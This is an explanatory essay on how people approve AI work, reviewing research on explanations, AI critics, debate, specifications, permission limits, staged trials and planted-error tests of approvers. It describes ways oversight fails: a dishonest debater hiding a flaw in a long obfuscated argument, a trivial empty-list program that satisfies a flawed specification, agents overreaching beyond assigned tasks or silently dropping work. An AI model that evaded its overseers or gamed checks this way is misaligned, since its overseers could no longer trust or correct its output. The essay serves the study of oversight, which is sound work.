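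The end of a task is also when people usually approve the work. But a tip about packing a car is different from a warning about a national drug supply, and a model may be more forthcoming when the stakes are high. The models tested date from May 2026 or earlier, and another language model graded their answers. Harfi and colleagues also found that scores at the end of a task were only loosely related to scores on standard tests of ability. They think this reflects how the models tend to behave as well as what they can do. If so, developers could probably raise the end-of-task scores by training or instructing models to speak up.

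Suppose an honest AI warns the minister about 90 of every 100 seriously flawed plans, and she rejects those and approves the rest. A clerk told to stamp every plan that came without a warning would catch just as many. The AI's judgement of what the minister would object to, rather than her approval, has made the ministry much safer.

Suppose the AI's judgement gets worse, and a new version warns her about only 45 of every 100 flawed plans. Her catch rate falls to 45 per cent, although she is just as careful as before. She hears fewer warnings and approves more plans, so the new version may even look like an improvement.

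Asking for more warnings has a drawback too. An AI that mentioned everything the minister might object to could give her hundreds of items, and she would have to work out which ones matter. If the AI picks the five most important, she depends on its choice.

### What her approval still adds

The minister does more than the clerk when a warning leaves her with a choice. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, and one supplier could cover for another. Adding a second supplier lowers the chance of a serious shortage from 5 per cent a year to 0.25 per cent. It costs 40 million a year, so it is worth buying if a serious shortage would do more than about 840 million of harm. The AI can estimate how many people would fall ill, but how much the ministry should pay to spare them depends partly on what the minister and her voters value.

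Like the manager who knew when customers file their claims, she may also have priorities that aren't in any document the AI has read, such as caring more about reliable supply in remote hospitals than about the national average. The AI could guess some of these from her past decisions, but she can correct its guesses.

Aghion and Tirole's formula suggests that she should explain such wishes early. With B at 100, e at 0.9 and α at 0.8, she expects 72 if she learns nothing about the plans. If she explains her wishes well enough to raise α to 0.95, she expects 85.5. If she instead studies the finished plans enough to have a 5 per cent chance of understanding them, she gains only 1.4, before accounting for her time. These values are invented, but an hour spent on the instruction could easily be worth more than an hour on a plan she can't follow.

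The minister's right to refuse can also get her information. In the basic model, the uninformed principal accepts whatever the agent recommends, but Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that this depends on the payoffs. If one of the projects the agent might propose would harm the principal, she can refuse to approve anything until he proves that his proposal isn't that one. The minister could likewise refuse every purchasing plan that comes without evidence of what would happen if each factory closed. This works only if her officials can verify the evidence and she knows which harm to ask about.

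An approver who can't tell good plans from bad ones sometimes has to approve all of them or none. Suppose 99 of every 100 plans gain 100 each and the other loses 20,000. Approving them all loses an average of 101 per plan, so she should refuse them all until somebody finds a way to tell them apart. Refusing is a real use of her authority, even though she hasn't judged any individual plan.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes a case where knowing what he wanted gave the approver a good deal of control. He had AI systems build a whole mobile app in a programming language he didn't read. He knew what people had to be able to do with the app, so he could test whether they could do it. When the text on one screen was too small, he explained that people had to be able to read it in a second, and the systems could apply that reason to later choices. He could also read and question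 their reasons for technical decisions, but he couldn't verify them. Lumbroso presents this as an illustration and acknowledges that a skilled user might have got good results anyway.

He proposes that the AI state, for every important choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. In the minister's case, the AI might have written, "I chose one supplier because you set no requirement for spare capacity. With such a requirement, I would have chosen two." She could then have seen what her instruction lacked without thinking of shortages herself, provided the AI counted the number of suppliers as an important choice.

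## Helping the approver judge: explanations, critics and debate

The health minister had the right to reject the drug plan, but nothing she saw gave her a reason to do so. Researchers have tried to give approvers such reasons by having the AI explain its recommendation, having a second AI look for flaws in it, or having two AIs argue about it in front of the approver.

Explanations, critics and debate can all make an approver more confident without making her better at telling good outputs from bad. If an explanation leads her to accept 10% more good outputs and 10% more bad ones, her approval is no stronger or weaker as evidence that an output is good.

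### Explanations that persuade

An explanation shows the approver the grounds for a recommendation, so she should be able to object when they are poor. Early experiments seemed to confirm this, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, noticed that the AI in them was usually so much better than the participants that they would have done best by always agreeing with it. In such a study, anything that makes people agree more often looks like an improvement. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent.

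Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 participants judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. People helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't improve on just showing the AI's confidence. The explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Explaining the AI's second most likely answer whenever it was unsure didn't produce a significant improvement either.

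Language models write much more fluent explanations than those systems did. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o made a prediction, and some participants also saw its reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Seeing the reasons made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and hardly changed their accuracy. The more persuasive reasons may also have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but this comes from an exploratory analysis.

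Explanations could still help by giving people a better idea of when they are likely to be wrong. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which explanations didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses but did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. An approver with a better sense of when they might be wrong could pass doubtful cases to someone else. But the physicians, unlike the migration manager, already knew enough to question an explanation.

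Researchers seldom test whether explanations help people. According to Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126 supported their claims with tests on people.

### The 228 evaluators

One of the few field experiments comes from a competition for new ideas in global health. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers decide which of 48 real entries met a minimum standard. The researchers randomly varied whether the screeners worked alone, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or saw the recommendation with reasons.

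When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a matter of fact, showing screeners the reasons made no difference to how often they followed it. When the recommendation was on a matter of judgement, screeners who saw reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often. This was equally true of experts and non-experts.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the researchers' conference paper on 3,002 decisions, finds that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the AI gave reasons, and that the reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a newer version of the paper, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions, and the reasons led screeners to reject more entries that a panel of experts would have let through.

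The two versions differ on whether AI with reasons is better than no AI. In both, adding reasons made people follow the AI's recommendation more often, but the results were no better than with the recommendation alone. Both versions measure quality against a panel's judgement because nobody yet knows which ideas would have worked. A panel can be wrong about an unusual idea.

The screeners' mouse movements suggest that reasons might benefit people who explore a recommendation more. Screeners who clicked around more in a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with reasons. The reasons may have given them something to look up, or they may have already disagreed and been looking for support.

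### Something to look up

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people do better when they can look something up. In the study, 308 people were given hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with a language model's answers. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how the odds that an answer was wrong change once we know that a participant agreed with it.

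| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Odds of error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.16 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.06 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.93 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.96 |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. The differences between the rows therefore matter more than the absolute levels. Explanations alone increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

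When the model was wrong, people who saw an explanation and sources accepted its answer almost as often as people who saw only the answer, but they rated their confidence higher, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.9.

Sources probably helped mostly the people who opened them. When participants clicked on at least one link, their agreement multiplied the odds of error by about 0.77, compared with 1.01 when they had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and they took about twice as long. Of the 308, 189 never opened a source. The links in the study were real and mostly accurate, which an approver can't assume in practice.

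Some explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. For the question about Brazil, the wrong explanation put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two-thirds. Participants rejected 30 per cent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 17 per cent of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had such contradictions, and most people still accepted the wrong answer. This warning sign will also become rarer as models become more consistent.

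The results make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to make the effort. In experiments with mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard. Solving a hard maze takes a long time, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall.

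For the manager, "the conversion keeps all active policies because it follows the standard procedure" is as hard to check as the plan. "The old database has 212,480 policies and the test copy has 208,455" is much less persuasive as a case for the plan, but an engineer can check it in a few minutes by repeating the count.

Even an explanation that is easy to get doesn't help much if the approver has an interest in not seeing it. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which people acting as loan officers could ask why an AI rated one applicant riskier than another. The explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many chose not to see it, and they were more likely to skip it when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid.

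### What would have changed the choice

Lumbroso proposes that the AI state what would have changed each important choice, which is one way to give the approver something easy to check. Every decision record would contain the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the AI's confidence, and a "falsifier", meaning the fact or event that would reverse the recommendation.

Such a record for page 87 of the migration plan might list two options for the policies without an end date: keep them or drop them. The AI recommends dropping them because it thinks they are abandoned drafts, and it is fairly confident. The falsifier reads, "If customers are still paying for any of these policies, keep them." The manager can't read database code, but she knows that the company's lifelong policies have no end date, so she would reject the plan at once.

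An AI trained to win approval may produce whatever falsifier sounds good. Lumbroso concedes this and suggests a test. Someone who took no part in the work reads the record and predicts what the AI would choose if a particular fact were different. Somebody then gives the same AI the original task with that fact changed and compares its choice with the prediction.

His worked example concerns how an app keeps its users logged in. According to the record, the AI would switch to another method if the company needed a stolen login to stop working at the next request. If the tester adds that requirement and the AI sticks to its first method, the falsifier may have played no real part in the AI's choice. If the tester changes only the app's colours and the AI switches anyway, the record has probably left out a reason, or the AI's choices are partly random.

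A record that passes this test predicts what the AI will do, but the choice can still be bad. An AI might drop the policies every time and truthfully report why. The test also takes effort, so Lumbroso suggests using it on a sample of decisions. He supports the idea with examples from his own projects, which he calls "illustrations, not controlled evidence". In one, a record contained a recommendation to switch off a software option by default. A collaborator checked the premise and found that the option had been off since 2022, so they withdrew the recommendation and kept the mistake on file. The stated reason gave the collaborator something to check, but Lumbroso doesn't claim that the record led to the discovery, and he reports no trial of whether approvers reject more bad work when they have such records.

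### Critics

An AI critic lists possible flaws in the output, such as "this step deletes every policy without an end date", and the approver sees the list alongside the output. People can often judge whether a flaw is real much more easily than they can find it, as Leike argued about bugs in code.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), was an early system of this kind. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and wrote a description of each bug. OpenAI trained the critic on examples like these with human feedback. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the reviewers did, but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as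 the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

This is roughly what one would expect from the rates of catches and false alarms. Say a critic complains about 80 per cent of flawed plans and, wrongly, about 30 per cent of sound ones. The manager can't judge the complaints, so she rejects every plan that gets one. Her approval multiplies the odds that a plan is flawed by 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. A database engineer who recognises nine in ten of the real complaints and dismisses nine in ten of the false ones would catch 72 per cent of the flawed plans and reject only 3 per cent of the sound ones. His approval multiplies the odds by 0.28/0.97, which is also about 0.29. His approval is therefore no better evidence that a plan is sound than the manager's, but he rejects far fewer sound plans. A company that kept rejecting nearly a third of its sound plans would soon stop using the critic.

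In readers' opinion, newer models write better criticism. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports on a comparison by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard, who run a service that pays academics to review draft papers. They took 134 of these reviews and had a Claude model write a matching one for each. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI's review 87 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5, used as a second judge, rated the AI's review better overall in every pair.

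The sample is small, with about thirty verdicts by three editors, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. More importantly for an approver, the editors judged the quality of the reviews, not the share of serious errors the reviews caught. A thorough, courteous and well-organised review can still miss a fatal error.

At the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, organisers tried criticising the reviews instead. Thakkar and colleagues sent automated feedback to randomly selected reviewers, pointing out problems such as vague comments, and 27 per cent of those who received it revised their reviews. This shows that some busy experts will act on an AI's criticism, but not whether doing so helps them catch more wrong papers.

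### When the author and the critic miss the same things

An honest author fixes the flaws it notices before submitting its work, so a critic may catch a smaller share of the remaining flaws than its test results suggest. Suppose a model would notice 80 of every 100 flaws in a set of plans. If it writes the plans itself and checks them properly, 20 flaws remain. An equally good critic would find 16 of those 20 if its blind spots were unrelated to the author's, and none if they were identical. If it shared most of the author's blind spots, it might find five, a catch rate of 25 per cent compared with 80 per cent in testing.

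Tests with planted errors can therefore overstate a critic's ability, because they still include errors that a similar model would notice and that nobody has filtered out. McAleese and colleagues partly avoided this by also testing CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own.

The study of several hundred models mentioned earlier found that models often give the same wrong answer, particularly the more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5's judgments favored the AI's reviews even more than the editors' did, though the editors saw only ten pairs.

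Giving the critic different information probably helps more than using a critic from another company. Even if both models assume that a policy without an end date is an abandoned draft, a critic with access to the payment records could still find the mistake.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and the approver decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. The approver can know much less than the debaters, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes in terms the approver understands.

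The minister's three drug suppliers show how this might work. One system argues that the supply is secure because the three firms can cover for each other. The other replies that all three buy the active ingredient from the same factory. If the first denies it, the minister can settle the dispute by checking which factory is named on three invoices, without having to think of the question herself.

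Debate can also greatly reduce how much the judge has to read. If a plan has 200 parts and one is faulty, the critical debater can say which half contains the fault, then which half of that half, and so on. After eight rounds, the judge has only one part to examine. A reviewer who read 20 parts at random would probably miss the fault. In a mathematical version with perfect debaters, Irving and colleagues showed that a judge who can check only short, simple claims could settle questions far harder than those with short proofs.

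All of this depends on the critical debater knowing where the fault is. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, describe how a dishonest debater can avoid exposure by building an argument of, say, 100 plausible steps that leads to a false conclusion. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which, so the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say where the argument fails. If only one step is wrong and the honest debater picks a step at random, the judge will find nothing wrong with it 99 times out of 100. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some true claims need them.

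Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, states how probable each one is, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a smaller claim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until the question is simple enough for the judge.

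The estimator can respond to the 100-step argument by giving each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37 per cent, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. The prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, and it can't do so reliably if it doesn't know where the mistake is.

But if each step had a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 90 per cent chance, and the estimator might find it very hard to tell 99 from 99.9. The proof therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences. These may include a case resting on several separate pieces of evidence, but probably not a migration plan that fails if any one of its 100 steps is wrong. The theorem also assumes ideal debaters and a judge who gets the simple questions right,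 so it doesn't show how well people would do.

### Debates with human judges

Experiments on whether debate helps human judges have given mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people short arguments for two possible answers to hard questions about a text. The arguments didn't help them, even when each side could reply to the other. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used longer debates between skilled human debaters about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

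Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate similar stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges got 88 per cent right, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. If the judges were as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one, then accepting an answer multiplied the odds that it was wrong by about 0.14, which is close to what Deeks and Altman would call strong evidence.

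In both successful experiments, debaters could show the judge exact quotations from the story, and the judge could trust that the quotations were real. The judge was in the same position as the participants with good sources in the study by Kim and colleagues, except that the debaters had also picked out the relevant lines.

Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed claims about Covid-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. People's judgments were about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AIs than after advice from one. Those who began with doubts about mainstream science gained less than the others.

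The single adviser is a weak baseline in these comparisons if it argues for the wrong side half the time. A manager whose AI is right about 95 per cent of plans would do very well by believing it, and a debate that included persuasive arguments for the bad plans and against the good ones could make her decisions worse. To be worth her time, debate would have to lead to better decisions than the AI's ordinary advice does.

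### Debates with model judges

Researchers can run thousands of debates if a weaker model stands in for the human judge. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, these model judges answered 76 per cent of questions correctly with debate and 48 per cent without. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On every task, debate did better than a single adviser assigned a side at random. Debate also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. That comparison gave mixed results on tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters were more capable than the judge but had the same information.

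A model judge doesn't get tired or bored, and it may share the debaters' blind spots, so these results could be better or worse than people's. The difference between the tasks is still worth taking seriously, because the manager is in both situations. She hasn't read the 140 pages, so a debater could help her by quoting page 87. But the quotation would be a line of database code, and to use it she would need the debater to explain that it deletes 4,025 policies and an engineer to count them.

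## Approving something simpler: specifications, limits and trials

Explanations, critics and debates help the manager judge the migration plan, but she could also avoid judging it by approving a requirement she understands, "Every policy in the old database must be in the new one". An engineer could then check whether the plan meets that requirement by running the migration on a copy and comparing the policies in the old and new databases.

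This protects the company only if both parts work. Suppose 70 of every 100 bad plans break a rule that she has approved, and the comparison detects 95 per cent of those breaches. She then catches 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67 per cent, of the bad plans. A perfect comparison would raise this only to 70 per cent, because the other 30 bad plans break none of her rules.

### The empty list

A specification states what an output must do. In software, a computer can often check a program against its specification. Tests do this for a few chosen inputs. A formal proof can cover every possible input, and a computer can check its steps, as Lean does for proofs of theorems. Either way, the person who approves the specification doesn't have to read the code.

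Suppose a company wants a program that finds the customers who appear on both of two lists. The specification has two rules: everyone in the result must be on both lists, and nobody may be in the result twice. An AI system submits this program:

```
def common(a, b):
    return []
```

The program ignores both lists and always returns an empty one. It obeys the rules, since an empty list has no wrong names and no repeats, and a computer could prove that it obeys them for every input. The specification lacks a rule that everyone on both lists must appear in the result.

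*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a real specification with this gap. GPT-4 wrote it in Dafny, a programming language designed for machine-checked proofs, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". The migration could fail the same way. If the manager had approved the rule "every policy in the new database must match one in the old database", a plan that dropped 4,025 policies would have passed.

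Lahiri also describes a way to find such gaps before anyone writes the program. The method takes a case with a known answer, changes the answer, and checks whether the specification rejects the wrong one. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 have 2 and 3 in common. The two rules reject the wrong answers 1, 2, 3 and 2, 2, 3, but they accept 2 on its own, so they don't catch missing items. Somebody still has to supply the right answer, and Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct.

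Users may not notice that a request is ambiguous. "Remove the duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4" could produce 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. A system called TiCoder writes several candidate programs, looks for an input that gives them different results, and asks the user whether a particular result is right. Lahiri reports that in a study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 84 per cent of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40 per cent without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems. Someone who can't program could probably answer many of TiCoder's questions.

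Another approach is to translate the finished code into plain English, mostly by fixed rules, so that the description doesn't gloss over awkward details as a summary might. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, examined 394 bugs in code from two models and judged that about 82 per cent were visible in such a description. A little under half of the visible bugs arose because the request had left something open, so that a program might, for example, filter out records the user expected to keep, much as the migration did. Most of the bugs that weren't visible involved details of the programming language that a plain description doesn't make clear. The two experienced programmers who decided which bugs were visible already had the error messages, so a user without that help would presumably notice fewer.

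Formal specifications can be as hard to judge as code. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people sets of formal rules for a simulated game of capture the flag and asked whether the rules would keep a player safe and let it finish its task. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time. They tended to approve, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. An approver given two pages of logical symbols instead of a 140-page plan may still be unable to tell whether to approve it.

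People also delegate the specification itself. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examines software that students built with AI agents. In six projects, an agent had submitted every specification, and one student's whole instruction was "you can write the spec". About 14 per cent of the specifications arrived with the code they described, so some may have recorded what the code did instead of determining what it should do. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, people reviewed the specifications closely and never read the code line by line. The first version of the code appeared correct, but once specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped tasks or whole sections without warning.

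A specification therefore mainly addresses incapacity. It can also reduce inattention, because people are more likely to read one page than 140. But the approver has to understand each rule and notice when one is missing, and the second is much harder.

### Limits and the word "ask"

A limit rules out certain actions however good the AI's reasons are. The manager might forbid the AI to delete customer records or to spend more than 500 on storage. A firm limit helps when she can't evaluate the plan, because she still knows what she has ruled out, and when she isn't paying attention, because software can enforce it. But she needs to understand which losses matter and what the limit still allows. For example, an agent that may spend 500 per purchase can spend 50,000 in a hundred purchases.

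Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible. But people may not set firm limits even when they can.

The best evidence is the simulated-day experiment that *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes in full. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, had an AI assistant that handled email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks; one was posting publicly that the user was travelling.

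One group approved or denied every action. For another, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent the rest to the participant. People in the last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action (34 people) | AI model reviewed first (44) | Set their own rules (35) |
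|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

People who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreaching actions they faced, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133. If they had approved these prompts as rarely as the other group did, they would have blocked about 61 per cent of the overreach, slightly more than that group.

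The experiment doesn't show why they approved so many. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already been careful. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules, which weakens the random assignment, but the gap was 25 points among the 94 people from the original recruitment. No real money or messages were at stake, which could have made everyone more relaxed. Some of the overreach may also have been welcome. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, 30 of the 34 people in the first group agreed, which is hard to call a failure of oversight. A more worrying result is that 17 of 23 people with an "ask" rule let the assistant read private messages it didn't need.

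The few firm limits blocked overreaching actions, but some also blocked actions that the tasks required. Ten of the 16 "never" rules covered private information, and these blocked 20 overreaching actions and no necessary ones. The other six blocked 11 overreaching actions and 11 necessary ones. For example, "Never spend money" stops the assistant from buying a lounge pass, but also from booking the ride to the airport that the user asked for.

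Narrower limits would reduce this problem, but somebody has to write them. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could propose a rule that allows them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. The user would have to confirm the new rule, but a tired user might do that carelessly too, and later messages to that person would then go out without approval.

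The software must also correctly identify which tools a limit covers. In another test, Yan had an AI model sort an agent's tools into categories from their names and descriptions, then simulated "never" rules using those categories. The rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the failure rate might be lower with ordinary ones. For its most important limits, a company can avoid the problem by withholding access, for example by never giving the agent the password to the live database.

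### Trying it on one customer in a hundred

A trial lets the approver see what a plan does instead of predicting it. The engineers could migrate a copy of the database, then the records of 1 per cent of customers, then 10 per cent, then the rest. The manager doesn't have to understand the date conversion to compare two counts or read the complaints. Customers might also report a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

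Suppose a flawed plan would cost a company 1 million if applied to every customer, and a trial on 1 per cent of customers has a 60 per cent chance of exposing the flaw. The trial would cost 10,000, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it would miss the flaw and the company would lose the other 990,000, so the expected loss is 406,000. If an approver instead read the plan and caught flawed plans 13.6 per cent of the time, the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands, the expected loss would be 864,000.

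The engineers have to be able to undo each stage, for example by keeping the old database running for a month. For an agent's smaller actions, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel, or an undo button afterwards. The undo button helps an inattentive user more, because they may only notice the mistake the next day. Neither helps a user who can't tell that the action was a mistake.

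Some harms can't be undone, such as the harm done when an assistant emails a customer's medical records to a stranger. A small trial still limits the number of victims, but that helps little when a single failure would be a disaster, as with a plan that could release a dangerous virus.

Other harms appear too slowly for a trial to detect. The health minister's supplier closed its factory two winters after she approved the drug plan. A six-month trial in one region would probably have shown lower prices and full shelves. If a supplier has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year, a year-long trial has a 95 per cent chance of showing no failure. A regional trial would also miss any harm that appears only at full scale, such as other drug makers leaving the market.

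A trial must be large to detect rare harms. If a conversion damages one record in a thousand, a trial of 500 records has about a 61 per cent chance of including no damaged record. The engineers would need about 3,000 records for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

The manager's case combines several of these difficulties. A customer with a lifelong policy might not discover that it was missing until her family made a claim, so the manager would have to understand what to count, how long to wait, and whether the engineers could reverse the migration. Trials do little to prevent inattention, and asking the manager to approve four stages instead of one could make it worse. She could avoid that by deciding beforehand that the migration stops if the two counts differ, without anyone having to ask her.

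### Asking someone who can judge it

When an approver can't evaluate something, the simplest remedy is sometimes to ask a different approver. The manager could approve the Saturday without logins and leave the date conversion to a database engineer, so that each decides something they can evaluate.

She still has to know what kind of expert the plan needs, and she should ask what the expert examined. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers shouldn't benefit from the output they approve. An engineer who gets a bonus if the migration finishes by Monday is a poor choice, even if he knows a lot about databases.

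An independent expert also needs access to the evidence. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) discuss the most extensive outside review of an AI developer so far in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They write that redactions covered most of the decisive evidence, and that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety dropped out of the review partway through. Even an honest, expert review can leave the main question open, so reviewers should list what they couldn't check.

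Experts with full access miss errors too. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and rejected 10 per cent of the correct ratings, so their approval multiplied the odds of an error by 0.56/0.90, or about 0.62. This is much stronger evidence than the 0.89 for people approving commands, but still weak by Deeks and Altman's standard. The experts caught 29 per cent of the ratings that were wrong by two points and 55 per cent of those wrong by four. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, so errors in a date conversion might be easier to agree on.

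### Guns that aren't there

Few organisations know these two rates for their own approvers. Planting errors is an established way to estimate the catch rate, and many airports do it every day. While a security officer inspects X-ray images of luggage, software sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer spots it. Under EU rules, an officer whose catch rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

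*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88 per cent at one European airport. The fake weapons may also help officers stay alert. Real threats are so rare that people become less likely to report one, and the fakes make threats more common and give officers regular feedback. This addresses inattention directly, whereas retraining after a poor score mainly addresses incapacity.

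However, the officers may be noticing that an image looks fake rather than recognising the weapon in it. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of these images, and about a third appeared to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If the unrealistic images are easier to catch, the officers would catch fewer than 88 per cent of real weapons.

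Anthropic also planted errors when it showed its testers dangerous commands, but those testers were hired for a study. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies test their own decision-makers. A company would plant flawed proposals among those its decision-makers receive from AI agents, for example on whether to deploy a new model, and report how many of the flawed ones they override. Pistillo and colleagues point out that clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results the inspectors know. Companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors in this way, but they found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They concede that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

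A company could test someone who approves migration plans by planting faults in 50 plans and mixing them with sound ones. Without the sound plans, the approver could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If she catches 22 of the 50, her catch rate is probably between 30 and 58 per cent, which is imprecise but far more informative than an approval rate. Someone must remove the planted faults before the engineers start work.

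The faults planted to test human approvers should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may have different weaknesses, but it would be unwise to plant only wrong numbers, which are easy to insert and perhaps easier to find than omissions.

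Planted errors can also help show whether an approver missed faults because she wasn't paying attention or because she couldn't recognize them. The company could return the 28 missed plans to her, tell her that each contains a serious fault, and give her as long as she wants. If she finds 20 of the faults, lack of attention or time probably explains most of her misses. If she finds two, she needs an expert or something simpler to approve. Knowing that every plan has a fault makes this test easier than her real job, so the result will overstate how many faults she could find by paying attention.

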